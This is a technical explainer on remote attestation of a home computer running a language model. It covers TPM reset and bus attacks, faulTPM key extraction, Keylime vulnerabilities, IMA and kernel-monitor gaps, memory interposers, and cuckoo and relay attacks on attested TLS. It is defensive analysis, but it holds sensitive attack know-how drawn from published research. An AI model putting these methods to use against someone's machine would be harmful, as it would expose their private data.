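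To do this, the intruder needs to know which measurements to send, but doesn't need to break any cryptography. Anyone with administrator access can read the measurements in the machine's event log. Writing working firmware for the particular board is harder. In Keylime's example of a well-protected server, a separate controller on the board authenticates the firmware before loading it. Gaming computers generally don't have such a controller.

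Many PC processors can do a similar job through hardware-verified boot. Intel introduced its version, Boot Guard, in 2013, and AMD's is called Platform Secure Boot. The computer's manufacturer permanently programs a fingerprint of its public key into the chip. At each start, the processor or its security controller checks the signature on the first block of firmware and can refuse to run it if the signature is wrong. If it does, an intruder who has only rewritten the flash chip is left with a computer that doesn't start, and the owner would notice that it had stopped responding.

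Secure boot offers little protection against replaced firmware, because the firmware itself makes that check and the replacement can leave it out.

Hardware-verified boot helps only if the manufacturer has switched it on, and manufacturers have often left it off on desktop motherboards sold for home-built computers. On Intel machines, the free Linux program fwupd can report whether Boot Guard is active. The owner should check this at home before relying on remote reports, since an intruder's firmware might later falsify the result.

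The manufacturer's private key also has to stay secret. In 2023 criminals published data stolen from MSI, a large maker of gaming boards and laptops, including Boot Guard signing keys for many of its products. An intruder with those keys could sign malicious firmware that the hardware in an affected computer would accept. A software update can't easily fix this, because the key's fingerprint is permanently stored in the chip.

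An owner in 2026 therefore can't assume from a computer's age or price that the first code it runs is trustworthy. If hardware-verified boot is on and its key hasn't leaked, an intruder must exploit another flaw to replace the firmware. If verified boot is off, an intruder who has prepared for that board may need only the 10 to 30 minutes estimated earlier to rewrite the chip, and every later quote can pass.

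### Whether the measurements reach the TPM intact

Even if the firmware is trustworthy, a passing attestation is unreliable if an intruder can interfere with the TPM itself. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, soldered to the motherboard or attached as a plug-in module. It has its own reset pin and communicates with the rest of the computer over exposed electrical connections.

In a reset attack, the intruder resets the TPM while the processor keeps running. The TPM clears its registers as though the computer had restarted, and software already running can then send it the measurements of a genuine start-up. Bernhard Kauer showed in 2007 that grounding a reset line could trigger such a reset. In 2024 Mate Kukri showed that on some Intel computers with discrete TPMs, software could trigger it without any wiring, because the manufacturer's firmware had left the relevant pin unlocked. The software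 attack is worse for the owner because a rootkit could carry it out long after the intruder has left.

In a bus attack, an interposer on the wires between the processor and the TPM can replace the measurement of an altered boot loader with that of the original. Jeremy Boone of the security company NCC Group built such a device, TPM Genie, in 2018. On a desktop board whose TPM is a plug-in module, fitting one may not require soldering. The owner could find the device by opening the case, but not by checking the quotes.

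TPM 2.0, the current standard, lets software authenticate and encrypt its exchanges with the chip. Linux has been able to protect the kernel's own traffic this way since version 6.10, released in 2024. But the protection starts only once the kernel is running, and the firmware has usually sent the earlier measurements unprotected by then.

A firmware TPM avoids both of these attacks as described, because it runs inside the processor or chipset and has no separate reset pin or exposed bus. Many current home computers use one by default. However, a firmware TPM does not stop replaced firmware from sending false measurements, and it may have its own weaknesses in protecting the signing key.

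### Whether the signing key is still secret

An intruder with a copy of the signing key can answer each new nonce with a correctly signed quote that contains whatever register values the owner expects. They can do this from any computer, without falsifying the registers themselves.

In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published faulTPM, an attack of this kind on AMD's firmware TPMs. The attack briefly disturbs the voltage supplied to the processor so that a small secure processor inside it makes an error. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD faulTPM Exploit Targets Zen 2 and Zen 3 Processors* (2023), the attacker can then extract a secret unique to that processor. The attacker uses the secret to derive the keys that protect the TPM's stored data, which is on the same flash chip as the start-up firmware.

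According to SoS-VO's *AMD TPM Exploit*, the researchers used about $200 worth of parts and needed several hours of physical access. That is too long for a twenty-minute break-in but feasible for an intruder who knows the owner is away for the weekend. The machine couldn't answer messages for much of that time, so the owner might notice a long silence. Afterwards it would behave normally and its attestation reports would pass.

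AMD's August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, confirmed that the attack could affect processors based on the company's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 designs. The list includes the desktop Ryzen 3000, 4000 and 5000 series and the Threadripper 2000, 3000 and 5000 series, any of which an owner might use to run language models. It also includes some laptop processors numbered in the 7000s, such as the 7030 series, so a high model number doesn't guarantee a newer design.

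AMD said that the attack required prolonged physical access to each machine, and that physical attacks were outside the protection model for these products. It thought a fix might be possible on computers with an additional embedded security controller, and advised manufacturers to investigate. The bulletin doesn't list processors based on Zen 4 or later designs. This is mildly encouraging for owners of newer machines, but a list of confirmed cases isn't evidence that unlisted processors resist the attack.

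A new signing key may not end the exposure. An intruder who kept the processor's secret might need only a fresh copy of the flash chip's contents to recover the new key, and a rootkit could perhaps obtain that copy without another visit. Once an owner has good reason to suspect this attack, replacing the processor is safer than resetting its TPM.

Research published in 2024 showed that an attacker could calculate the private key of certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM from only nine signatures, without measuring the chip's timing or power use. A firmware update can prevent new leaks, but signatures collected before the update still reveal the old key, so an owner of an affected machine should install the update and then create a new signing key. The same research found timing leaks in several discrete TPMs made by Nuvoton, so buying a separate chip doesn't guarantee that the key stays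 secret either.

These attacks are harder than altering a disk, and there is no public evidence that intruders have used them in homes. They are probably a minor concern for an owner whose main worry is a former partner with a key to the house. A police unit with weeks to prepare could buy the same processor and practise, so the published attack times are less reassuring in that case.

### Whether the verifier is sound

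None of this protection helps if the verifier accepts something it should reject. Public databases recorded three serious flaws in Keylime between November 2025 and May 2026.

In the most relevant flaw, the verifier used the same nonce for every challenge in one of Keylime's two modes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-6420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker with full control of the monitored machine could collect valid quotes in advance, compromise the machine, and then submit the old quotes as new. *CVE-2026-6420* (2026), an entry in the Mend.io database, lists the affected versions as 7.14.0 up to, but not including, 7.14.2.

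Miggo's *CVE-2026-6420* estimates that an attacker could stockpile 50 to 200 quotes, enough to hide a compromise for about 8 to 33 minutes at the default settings, or roughly ten seconds per quote. In the earlier example, an intruder who left at 11:20 would run out of quotes before noon. If the owner saw the resulting failure, the 13:00 message would still be protected. The same stock might last longer if the verifier requested reports less often.

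The second flaw affected the registrar, the part of Keylime that stores the monitored machines' public keys. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709* rates it critical because anyone who could reach the registrar over the network could list machines, retrieve their public TPM data and delete their entries without authenticating. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026) lists versions 7.12.0 to 7.13.0 as affected. Deleting the home machine's entry would disrupt its reports and could make an intrusion look like a technical fault, but it would not forge a passing attestation.

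The third flaw could have undermined a pass more seriously. OSV's *CVE-2025-13609* (2025) reports that an attacker could register a different TPM under an existing machine's identifier and overwrite its identity. A later report might then carry a valid signature from the wrong chip.

An owner can fix these flaws by updating Keylime, and can reduce the risk from similar ones by keeping the registrar off the public internet. The disclosures also show that people are examining Keylime, so a verifier the owner wrote isn't safer just because it has no published flaws. The rented server that runs the verifier needs the same care as any other security device, because someone who takes it over can send the owner a pass whatever the home machine reports.

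### Whether the expected values are right

Even a sound verifier will pass a compromised machine if the owner recorded the reference values after an intruder altered it, because the altered software becomes the standard for every later check. The safest time to record them is just after a clean installation, before the machine has been left alone in the house. The owner should also copy the TPM's public key by hand then, since by default Keylime doesn't verify which computer a newly registered key belongs to.

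A verifier that accepts anything with a valid manufacturer's signature can accept software with known weaknesses. Keylime describes an attack on secure boot in which the intruder installs an old boot loader with a known weakness. The firmware accepts it because the signature is genuine, and manufacturers can't easily revoke the signing key because many computers would then fail to start. A verifier that accepts only the hashes of current boot loaders will reject the old one. For the same reason, the owner should remove a kernel's hash from the list of accepted hashes once an update has replaced that kernel.

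Fixed register values no longer match after a routine update, so Keylime recommends checking each entry in the event log separately. The owner can then see, for example, that only the kernel has changed, and compare its hash with the one from the official update.

This works less well for the initrd. Many Linux systems build that file on the computer itself, so its hash can differ between machines and no publisher can supply the expected value. An owner who is away and sees a changed initrd after an automatic update can't easily tell whether the update changed it or someone altered the passphrase program. Some systems avoid the problem by distributing the kernel and initrd together as one signed file.

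The older Linux notes show how an owner can come to excuse a warning. When a new kernel causes a mismatch, the procedure they describe is to unlock the machine anyway and then record the new values. The notes mention that this could be an avenue of attack, and it is, because an intruder who visits on the night of an update can hope that the owner will blame the update for the mismatch and accept the altered software.

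The simplest remedy is to turn off automatic restarts and update only when at home. The owner can then install the update, restart, check which entries changed and save the new values before leaving. Important security fixes will have to wait until the owner gets back, and on a long trip that delay may be a worse risk than a false failure. An owner who can't wait should calculate the new hashes on another trusted device before the home machine restarts.

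### Tools an individual can use

Keylime can do the remote checks, though it was designed for fleets of servers. Its agent runs on the home machine and collects quotes and logs, while the registrar and verifier can run on a small rented server. openSUSE offers ready-made agent and verifier configurations in MicroOS, one of its Linux systems, which saves some setup work. Keylime can also check hashes of files that Linux measures as programs use them, so its record can extend beyond the kernel.

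In Keylime's standard mode, the verifier connects to the home machine. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, so the owner would have to open a port or, preferably, set up a private network between the two. In push mode, the agent connects to the verifier instead. This suits a home better, but Keylime still labels it experimental, and the fixed nonce was in this mode.

Push mode also makes it harder to request a report just before sending a private message, which would give the best protection. The agent starts each check on its own schedule, and the owner can only look up the latest result and its age. If no new report arrives within five times the verifier's configured interval, the verifier stops accepting reports from that machine until the agent registers again or the owner reactivates it. A broadband fault could therefore mean that the owner has to reactivate the machine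 while away.

Heads and tpmtotp are for checks made in person. With tpmtotp, the TPM releases a stored secret only if its registers hold the expected values. The computer and the owner's phone, which has a copy of the secret, each combine it with the current time to produce a six-digit code. If the codes match, the owner has some assurance that the start-up software is unchanged before they type the disk passphrase. The method needs no server and takes a few seconds.

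Heads goes further by replacing the manufacturer's firmware with open-source firmware that measures itself and the rest of start-up. It can show the same kind of code, or have a small USB security key confirm the result with a light. It also checks the boot files against a signature made with the owner's own key, so the owner has to sign legitimate updates. Heads works on only a limited range of computers, which excludes many gaming motherboards. It also can't guarantee that the code it runs first hasn't been replaced, because an intruder who can rewrite the firmware chip might install a copy that sends false measurements.

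Anti Evil Maid, from the security-focused operating system Qubes OS, is another check of this kind and can also use time-based codes. Kicksecure's *Evil Maid Attack* describes it as incompatible with UEFI start-up, which rules it out for most recent PCs in their normal configuration. Anti Evil Maid also assumes that the processor and firmware are fully trustworthy.

| Tool | Where the owner checks | What the owner gets | Main difficulty at home |
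|---|---|---|---|
| Keylime | Anywhere | A pass or failure, with the log entries behind it | Needs an outside server and careful upkeep |
| tpmtotp | At the machine, during start-up | A code to compare with a phone | Updates require a new record; firmware may send false measurements |
| Heads | At the machine, during start-up | A code or a light, and a check of signed boot files | Supports few boards and replaces the firmware |
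| Anti Evil Maid | At the machine, during start-up | A recognisable secret or code | Needs an older start-up method |

The in-person tools can't warn an owner who is in another city, because nobody is there to read the screen. But they can help before the trip. An owner who restarts the machine and sees the right code before recording Keylime's reference values has better reason to trust later comparisons with those values.

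## Changes after start-up and hardware that is never measured

Even an accurate start-up record covers only the software the machine loaded as it started. Before sending a private message, the owner also needs to know that nothing has changed since then and that the record covers everything that can read model memory.

### A new signature on an old record

A system can change after somebody checks it and before somebody relies on the result. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A quote that puts a fresh signature on an old record does not rule out such a change.

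Suppose the home machine has run without a restart since 1 March. On 20 March an intruder enters at 11:00, finds the machine unlocked or uses a port with direct access to memory, and puts a rootkit into the running kernel. In the earlier toy arithmetic, the original software left the register at 178.

| Time | Event | Register | Kernel in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 07:00 | The machine starts and measures its software | 178 | Original | |
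| 20 March, 11:00 | Hourly report | 178 | Original | Pass |
| 20 March, 11:10 | The intruder adds the rootkit | 178 | Altered | |
| 20 March, 12:00 | Hourly report | 178 | Altered | Pass |
| 20 March, 13:00 | Report just before the private message | 178 | Altered | Pass |

The TPM is working as designed. A register changes only when software sends the TPM a measurement, and no software sent one at 11:10. The reports will keep passing until the machine restarts, so checking every minute instead of every hour would not help.

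Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, tested this on an ordinary desktop with a firmware TPM. Their system, meant to stop cheating in online games, makes the player's computer answer a server's nonce before each session. It detected tampering in all 500 scripted sessions, which included replaced programs, edited logs and replayed reports. Those sessions covered only tampering with files, logs, reports or the TPM itself. When they used two different methods to write code directly into a running program's memory, the server accepted the computer's report both times.

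Their timings are more encouraging. The first report took about 15 seconds, mostly because it had to read a log of about 8,000 entries, and later ones took about three seconds. An owner could easily wait that long before each private message, but the check would only be useful if it measured something that a rootkit would change.

### Hashing files as programs load them

Linux can continue its record after start-up with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Sailer, Zhang and colleagues introduced IMA at IBM in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004), and it has been part of the Linux kernel since 2009. Before a program runs or a library or kernel module loads, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends register 10 of the TPM with it. The owner gives the verifier a list of acceptable hashes. According to Keylime's *Run-time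 Integrity Monitoring*, the verifier marks a machine as failed if the log contains a file that does not match the list.

This would catch the simplest attack on a running machine. If the intruder loads a rootkit from a USB stick as a kernel module, IMA hashes the module before it can run, and the noon report fails. The rootkit then controls the kernel, including IMA, so it can stop IMA from recording anything further, but it can't remove its own hash from the register.

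IMA measures files, so it misses code that reaches memory by another route. It would have recorded nothing in Gedela and Yaswanth's two successful attacks, or in an attack through a port with direct memory access. *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) lists some known gaps, including small programs that an administrator can load into the Linux kernel through eBPF. IMA's standard policy also covers files that the administrator's account reads, but not everything an ordinary account reads. Much software for running models consists of Python scripts, and if an ordinary account passes an altered script to the Python interpreter, IMA may record only the genuine interpreter.

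Bohling and colleagues also found a way to run an altered program while IMA records the hash of the original. IMA reads a whole file to hash it, and Linux normally keeps the contents in spare memory for the program to use. If memory runs short, Linux discards some of the contents and later reads them from the disk again without hashing them again. A malicious disk can supply the original file on the first read and altered contents on the second.

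The test used a simulated disk and a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory. The attack failed against a 1 MiB program because the program stayed in memory. When the program was 768 MiB, too large to fit, the disk replaced all but 14 of about 201,000 pages in the section under attack. Smaller programs became vulnerable when other software competed for memory. The disk could not alter any of a 64 MiB program when the competing software used 1 MiB, but it could alter about 64 per cent of the program when that software used 256 MiB. It could also replace all the tested contents of a 1 MiB program if the program had finished, Linux had dropped it from memory, and somebody ran it again.

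Bohling and colleagues expected these conditions mainly in small industrial controllers. A home AI machine may meet them too, because a large model can fill most of its memory and push other files out. But the intruder first has to replace the disk or its firmware, which normally causes an interruption. Disk encryption is also a good defence, because a disk without the key can damage a file but can't make a working altered version. Without encryption, the owner can use dm-verity or fs-verity, two Linux features that check each block of a file whenever the system reads it.

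Ordinary configuration is probably a bigger weakness. In February 2025 Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told the Linux developers responsible for IMA that its log might not reflect everything a machine had run. IMA policies can exclude whole file systems, and Keylime can ignore files by their location, so a program in an excluded location may escape the check. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA that found five ways to evade detection and showed that unexpected system updates caused false failures. Automatically generated policies reduced both problems. An owner who writes the exclusions by hand, mainly to stop false alarms, could easily exclude a location where an attacker could hide a program.

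### Inspecting the running kernel

A kernel monitor looks for rootkits in memory rather than in files. Pendergrass and McGill's *LKIM* describes one such monitor, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed with the US National Security Agency. It compares the kernel's important data structures with a model of how they should look, and does not use a list of known rootkits.

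This works because a rootkit usually has to alter something to stay in control. For example, the kernel keeps a table of addresses that point to the code for tasks such as opening a file or listing a directory. A rootkit that hides files may replace one of these addresses with that of its own code. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) used LKIM to check that table, other such pointers and the kernel's code. They combined it with IMA, a TPM and strict limits on what each program could do, and this combination slowed their test system by only about 1.3 per cent.

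LKIM would probably detect an ordinary rootkit in the home machine at noon. A rootkit written to evade LKIM is harder to detect, because the current version uses eBPF to get its information from the kernel it is checking, and the rootkit could supply false answers to LKIM's requests. Older versions prevented this by running in a separate virtual machine that could read the kernel's memory directly. Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to that design, but assume for now that no attacker has tailored a rootkit to their checks.

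Their system also inspects only the kernel's memory. An intruder who wants conversations may not need to alter the kernel, since code injected into the model server can read every prompt. Bohling and colleagues mention DRIVE, a research system that compares a program's memory with the contents predicted from its file, but they found no open-source version. Such a comparison would still miss an attack that makes the program's own code run in the wrong order. *SoK* (2024), a survey of runtime integrity, describes systems that look for such attacks by recording the path a program takes through its code, but nobody has made this convenient for a large model server at home.

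Thomas and colleagues avoid inspecting most programs by starting a fresh copy for each message and ending it afterwards. Loading a large model for every message would be slow, but an owner can restart the model server once a day or before a sensitive conversation. Restarting removes code that exists only in the server's memory, and IMA can check the program's file as it starts again, but a rootkit in the kernel is unaffected.

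*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes how malware can also escape detection by erasing itself before the next check. A rootkit could copy last month's conversations and erase itself between hourly checks, and the monitor would find a clean kernel. The paper's remedy, RATA, is for small embedded devices. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), one version of RATA stores the time of the latest change to the device's program memory in a protected place. If that time is later than the last authorised update, the verifier can detect that something changed, even if somebody has since restored the original. Home PCs have no equivalent for their main memory, which programs legitimately change all the time.

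### Timing the graphics card

Most monitors examine main memory, but the graphics card has its own memory and processors. Software-based attestation tries to check such a device without relying on a secret key stored in it. The verifier sends a random challenge, which the device uses to compute a checksum of the checksum code itself. This code is as fast as its designers can make it and keeps the whole device busy, so altered code should return a wrong checksum or take longer to return the right one.

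Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, built this for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre graphics card. The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds, which would cause a false alarm in about one run in 200. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the checksum's loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

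That experiment left out the self-rewriting code that SAGE needs. This code changes some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running an altered checksum program while calculating the answer from an untouched copy elsewhere in memory. Self-rewriting limited the program to 75 per cent of the card's capacity, which made added instructions harder to detect. A variant that restored full use of the card took 8 to 39 minutes to verify, depending on the processor, which Ivanov and colleagues considered impractical. They demonstrated precise timing and self-rewriting code separately but did not combine them in a practical version.

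An owner in another city can't do the timing from a phone, because the margin is about a fifth of a millisecond and internet delays vary by far more. SAGE instead puts the verifier in the same computer, inside a protected area of the processor called an SGX enclave, which can attest itself to someone elsewhere. Intel has left SGX out of its recent processors for home computers.

SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the exact graphics card and its clock speed, and that no faster card in the machine is doing the work instead. Banks and colleagues note that software-based methods commonly assume the device gets no outside help during the check. An intruder who opens the case could add a faster card, and the timing check would no longer be reliable. SAGE's prototype relies on the graphics driver, which runs outside the enclave, where a kernel rootkit could alter it. Even if the card passed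 every check, a rootkit could read the prompt in main memory before the card processes it.

### Forcing a restart

Restarting the machine is cruder but more useful. A proper restart removes code that exists only in main memory, and the firmware then measures the boot loader and kernel again. In the earlier example, no report had revealed the rootkit, but a restart at 12:50 would remove it ten minutes before the private message. If the machine instead restarted nightly at 03:00, the rootkit could read messages for sixteen hours.

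*A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) uses restarts in a similar way for the small computers in cars. If one fails a check, the system restarts it when it is safe, so a false alarm causes little disruption. The owner of a home machine has to restart it without waiting for a failed check, because the rootkits that a restart removes leave the start-up record intact.

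A rootkit that controls the kernel might ignore the command and fake a restart by going silent for two minutes. The verifier can check for this because the TPM's signed statement includes a count of its resets. That count is weaker evidence on a computer with one of the TPM reset flaws described earlier.

Altered firmware and added hardware both survive a restart. If the rootkit copied itself into the boot loader or kernel on the disk, it will change the start-up measurements, but a copy that starts later as an ordinary program will show up only if IMA or something similar records it. Frequent restarts and IMA therefore work much better together than alone.

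The owner also has to get the machine working again. If the disk is encrypted, someone or something must supply the passphrase, and a way to supply it remotely gives the intruder another target.

### Recent or deep corruption

IMA relies on the kernel, a kernel monitor relies on the kernel or on whatever runs beneath it, and all the remedies so far rely on the firmware. Paul Rowe's *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (2016) works out what an attacker must do to avoid detection in such a system. He recommends measuring from the bottom up, checking each component before relying on it to check another.

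His example is a computer whose virus checker scans its files. One component measures the virus checker, another measures the kernel, and the firmware or hardware that starts everything has measured both of these measuring components. If the virus checker scans the files before it is measured, an attacker could have corrupted it weeks ago, let it give a false result, and repaired it just in time to pass. If it is measured first, the attacker has to corrupt it in the short interval between the measurement and the scan, or else have corrupted a component at a lower level.

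To state the result generally, let *t* be the component that the owner cares about. Let D¹(*t*) be the components that measure *t*, together with whatever those components need in order to run properly. Let D²(*t*) be the same thing one level down: whatever measures the members of D¹(*t*), and whatever those measurers need. Rowe proved that if all measurements came back clean, in bottom-up order, and *t* was corrupt anyway, at least one of these must be true:

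- Recent corruption: the attacker corrupted a member of D¹(*t*) after its own measurement and before the measurement of *t*.
- Deep corruption: the attacker corrupted a member of D²(*t*) at some time before the measurement of *t*.

The proof starts with a corrupt *t* whose measurement came back clean. Some member *m* of D¹(*t*) must have been corrupt during that measurement. An earlier measurement of *m* had also come back clean. If *m* was clean at that earlier time, the attacker corrupted it afterwards, which is the recent case. If *m* was already corrupt, something involved in measuring it must have been corrupt too, which is the deep case.

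The result assumes that an uncorrupted measurer never makes a mistake, although a corrupt one can give any answer, and that the first component, usually the firmware, is trustworthy. It also assumes that no component depends on itself, even indirectly, and that the verifier knows the order in which the measurements took place. Rowe acknowledges that circular dependencies are surprisingly common in real systems. Thomas and colleagues' system has one, because IMA checks the LKIM program while LKIM checks the kernel that contains IMA. The order is also hard to establish remotely. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) shows that TPM quotes don't always reveal it when an attacker can corrupt the components that send the measurements, and proposes a way of recording them that restores the guarantee.

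On the home machine, *t* is the model server. IMA hashes it when it starts, but that hash is reliable only if the kernel is uncorrupted. If the owner restarts the server at 12:55 on 20 March and the machine last measured its kernel on 1 March, any kernel corruption in those nineteen days counts as recent. Rowe's result still holds, but it gives the owner little assurance. A kernel monitor that ran at 12:54, from somewhere the kernel couldn't interfere with it, would cut that window from nineteen days to one minute.

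By then the intruder has been gone for an hour and a half and could hardly take advantage of that minute, but a device left behind could. For example, a card that can write to memory might remove the rootkit before the monitor runs and put it back afterwards, faster than any owner could send a message. Thomas and colleagues exclude attackers who can time a rapid corruption to avoid the checks, and say that measuring in the right order would be pointless against them.

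The deep case is less reassuring when the attacker has physical access. Rowe points out that his result is most useful when deeper components are harder to corrupt, which is usually true of attacks over the internet. An intruder who has opened the machine may find it easier to rewrite an unprotected firmware chip than to break into a well-maintained kernel. If that chip holds the first code to run, Rowe's guarantee no longer applies, because he assumes this code is sound.

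### Hardware that only listens

All these methods measure code or data inside the computer. An interposer between the processor and the memory modules can copy the signals that pass through it without changing the code or data. It runs any code of its own on its own circuits, and the computer never loads it. The firmware, boot loader, kernel and model server remain genuine, so their hashes are correct and the attestation passes.

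Neither more frequent measurement nor a better kernel monitor can detect an interposer, because the kernel is behaving as it should. Rowe's result doesn't cover this case either, since it applies only when the attacker has to corrupt one of the system's listed components. An interposer isn't listed, so it can leak the conversation without any recent or deep corruption.

Unlike a device that only listens, a memory-reading card has to send requests to the computer, and the IOMMU may block them, as described earlier. The firmware may measure start-up code stored on the card, but the card needn't supply any, and the record doesn't include the program running on the card's own processor.

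Attestation could detect some listening devices if genuine components had to identify themselves cryptographically and the connections between them were protected. Ordinary memory modules in home computers don't identify themselves this way. SAGE instead encrypts the data that crosses the connection to the graphics card, using a key kept inside the card's chip. A device on that connection can still copy the signals, but it can't read the conversation from them.

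## Whether the machine that answers is the machine at home

An attestation report is only data, so any computer on the network can forward it. An intruder can therefore leave one machine untouched to keep producing accurate reports while a different machine receives the owner's messages.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, described the basic form of this trick in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. He called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The attacker has put malicious software on the user's computer and also controls a second computer with a genuine TPM. When the verifier asks for a report, the messages travel as follows:

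1. The verifier sends a nonce to the user's computer.
2. The malicious software forwards the nonce to the second computer.
3. The TPM in the second computer signs that computer's register values together with the nonce.
4. The malicious software returns this quote, with the second computer's event log, as if both described the user's computer.

All the verifier's checks pass. In the earlier toy example, the altered computer's register holds 083, but the verifier receives a properly signed 178 from the other computer. The nonce rules out only old answers, and this one is new. The manufacturer's certificate correctly confirms that a genuine chip made the signature, but nothing in a quote shows which computer the chip is in.

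To do this to a home machine, an intruder would need a second computer whose measurements match the owner's reference values. The intruder could match most of them by buying the same motherboard and installing the same versions of its firmware and Linux.

### Recording the key of one chip

The remedy is a verifier that accepts reports only from the chip in the owner's machine. Parno considered having the manufacturer print a fingerprint of the TPM's key on the computer's case. The owner of a home machine can read the key from the machine itself before leaving it unattended.

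A TPM normally has an endorsement key, which identifies the chip and comes with the manufacturer's certificate, and a separate attestation key, which signs the quotes. The verifier can check that both are in the same chip by encrypting a secret so that the TPM will release it only if it holds both keys. The owner should save the fingerprints of both keys on the phone when recording the reference values. Reading the keys with software started from a trusted USB stick is safest, because a compromised operating system could supply the keys of a cuckoo's TPM instead.

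Clearing the TPM erases the attestation key, but an owner who has kept a record of the endorsement key as well can check remotely that a new attestation key belongs to the same chip. Replacing the motherboard, or the processor if the TPM is inside it, means enrolling again in person.

Someone who rents a cloud server can't easily do any of this. They never see the machine, and the provider may move their work to another one. Among the questions that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, collected from standards engineers is how a customer is supposed to learn the legitimate chip identifiers at all. Many cloud systems therefore accept any genuine chip that reports the right software. A poster by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, points out the consequence: one compromised TEE anywhere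 in the world could break the security of every connection that relies on such a check. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that encrypts and isolates a program's memory.)

Contrast, a system from Edgeless Systems for running protected programs in the cloud, had this weakness until recently. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), older versions accepted any valid report with the expected software and firmware, regardless of which machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from one TEE machine of their own could impersonate the service. Extracting those secrets is realistic. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes how researchers forged reports on Intel's TDX after brief physical access to a server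 whose software they controlled. A home verifier that accepts reports only from one recorded chip would reject a report from the attacker's machine.

### The original machine as an oracle

Recording the key lets the owner identify the chip that signs, but not the machine that reads the messages. If the owner checks the home machine with Keylime and writes to it through Signal, the check and the messages use separate connections, and nothing shows that both reach the same machine.

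At 11:00 the intruder copies the keys of the home machine's Signal account and connects a small device to its network cable. They leave at 11:20 without having changed the machine's software. The device blocks the machine's traffic to Signal but lets the attestation traffic through. At 13:00 the machine sends an accurate attestation report, which passes. The owner's private message then goes to the intruder's computer, which has the copied keys. The intruder is using the home machine as an oracle, a source of correct answers, without needing to control it.

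The intruder still has to get the keys. Signal's software keeps them in its own database on the disk, so an intruder could copy them from an unencrypted disk or an unlocked machine. If the machine is locked and its disk is encrypted, the intruder would need something like the direct memory attacks described earlier. Somebody with that much access could install a rootkit instead, but a kernel monitor may find it or a restart may remove it. Copying the keys leaves nothing on the machine to find, and the intruder would still have them after a restart at 12:50.

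To avoid suspicion, the intruder's computer would also have to answer as the owner's assistant does. The weights are probably public, but the intruder would also need the conversation history. Alternatively, they could take the original computer and use it elsewhere, keeping it powered during the move with equipment sold by forensic suppliers. Its TPM would continue to sign passing reports from another building.

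To link the two channels, the quote has to identify the connection itself, using a secret that the intruder's computer doesn't have. Sending the nonce through Signal and asking for a quote that contains it isn't enough if the home machine will answer a nonce from anyone, because the intruder's computer can read the nonce, forward it to the home machine and return the quote.

### Diversion and relay

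Most research on this problem concerns attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the handshake that begins a TLS connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most connections on the web. In the handshake, the client (here the owner's phone) and the server (the home machine) each send a number derived from a private value. Each side combines its own private value with the other's number to get the same shared secret, written *g^xy*, and derives the connection's encryption keys from it.

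There are two ways for the wrong machine to get through:

- In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a different machine, which presents a report about itself. The report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, but the client meant to reach another one.
- In a relay attack, the machine at the other end presents a report that a different machine produced.

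Diversion and relay need different remedies. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) recommend tying the report to a machine identifier to prevent diversion, and to the particular connection to prevent relay. The owner's recorded chip key is a machine identifier, so it prevents diversion. It also stops Parno's original relay attack, because the report would carry the wrong chip's signature, but it does not stop a relay that uses the right chip.

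Published descriptions often confuse relay attacks with diversion. For example, the entry for Contrast is titled as a relay attack, but the main flaw it describes, that the software accepted reports from any machine, is the usual cause of diversion.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

A report has a field for data that the requesting software supplies, which is where the nonce normally goes. Sardar, Dubeyko and their co-author Jean-Marie Jacquet tested seven choices for this field in protocols that send the report during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues list them, and where engineers have used them:

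| What the field contains | Where used |
|---|---|
| A nonce that TLS already includes in the client's opening message | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, in its earlier design |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
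| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

The entry for Meta's earlier design comes from Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*. Those slides also give the requirement that a safe choice has to meet:

for every report *ev* and all secrets *x* and *y*, if the client accepted *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server issued *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*

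A relay attack uses two connections, one between the client and the attacker and one between the attacker and the genuine server, each with its own *x* and *y*. The requirement has three levels, each referring to a different secret. At level 1 the secret is *g^xy*. At level 2 it is the client's handshake key, which also depends on both sides' opening messages. At level 3 it is the key that encrypts what the client sends after the handshake, such as the owner's private message. A protocol that meets one level also meets those below it.

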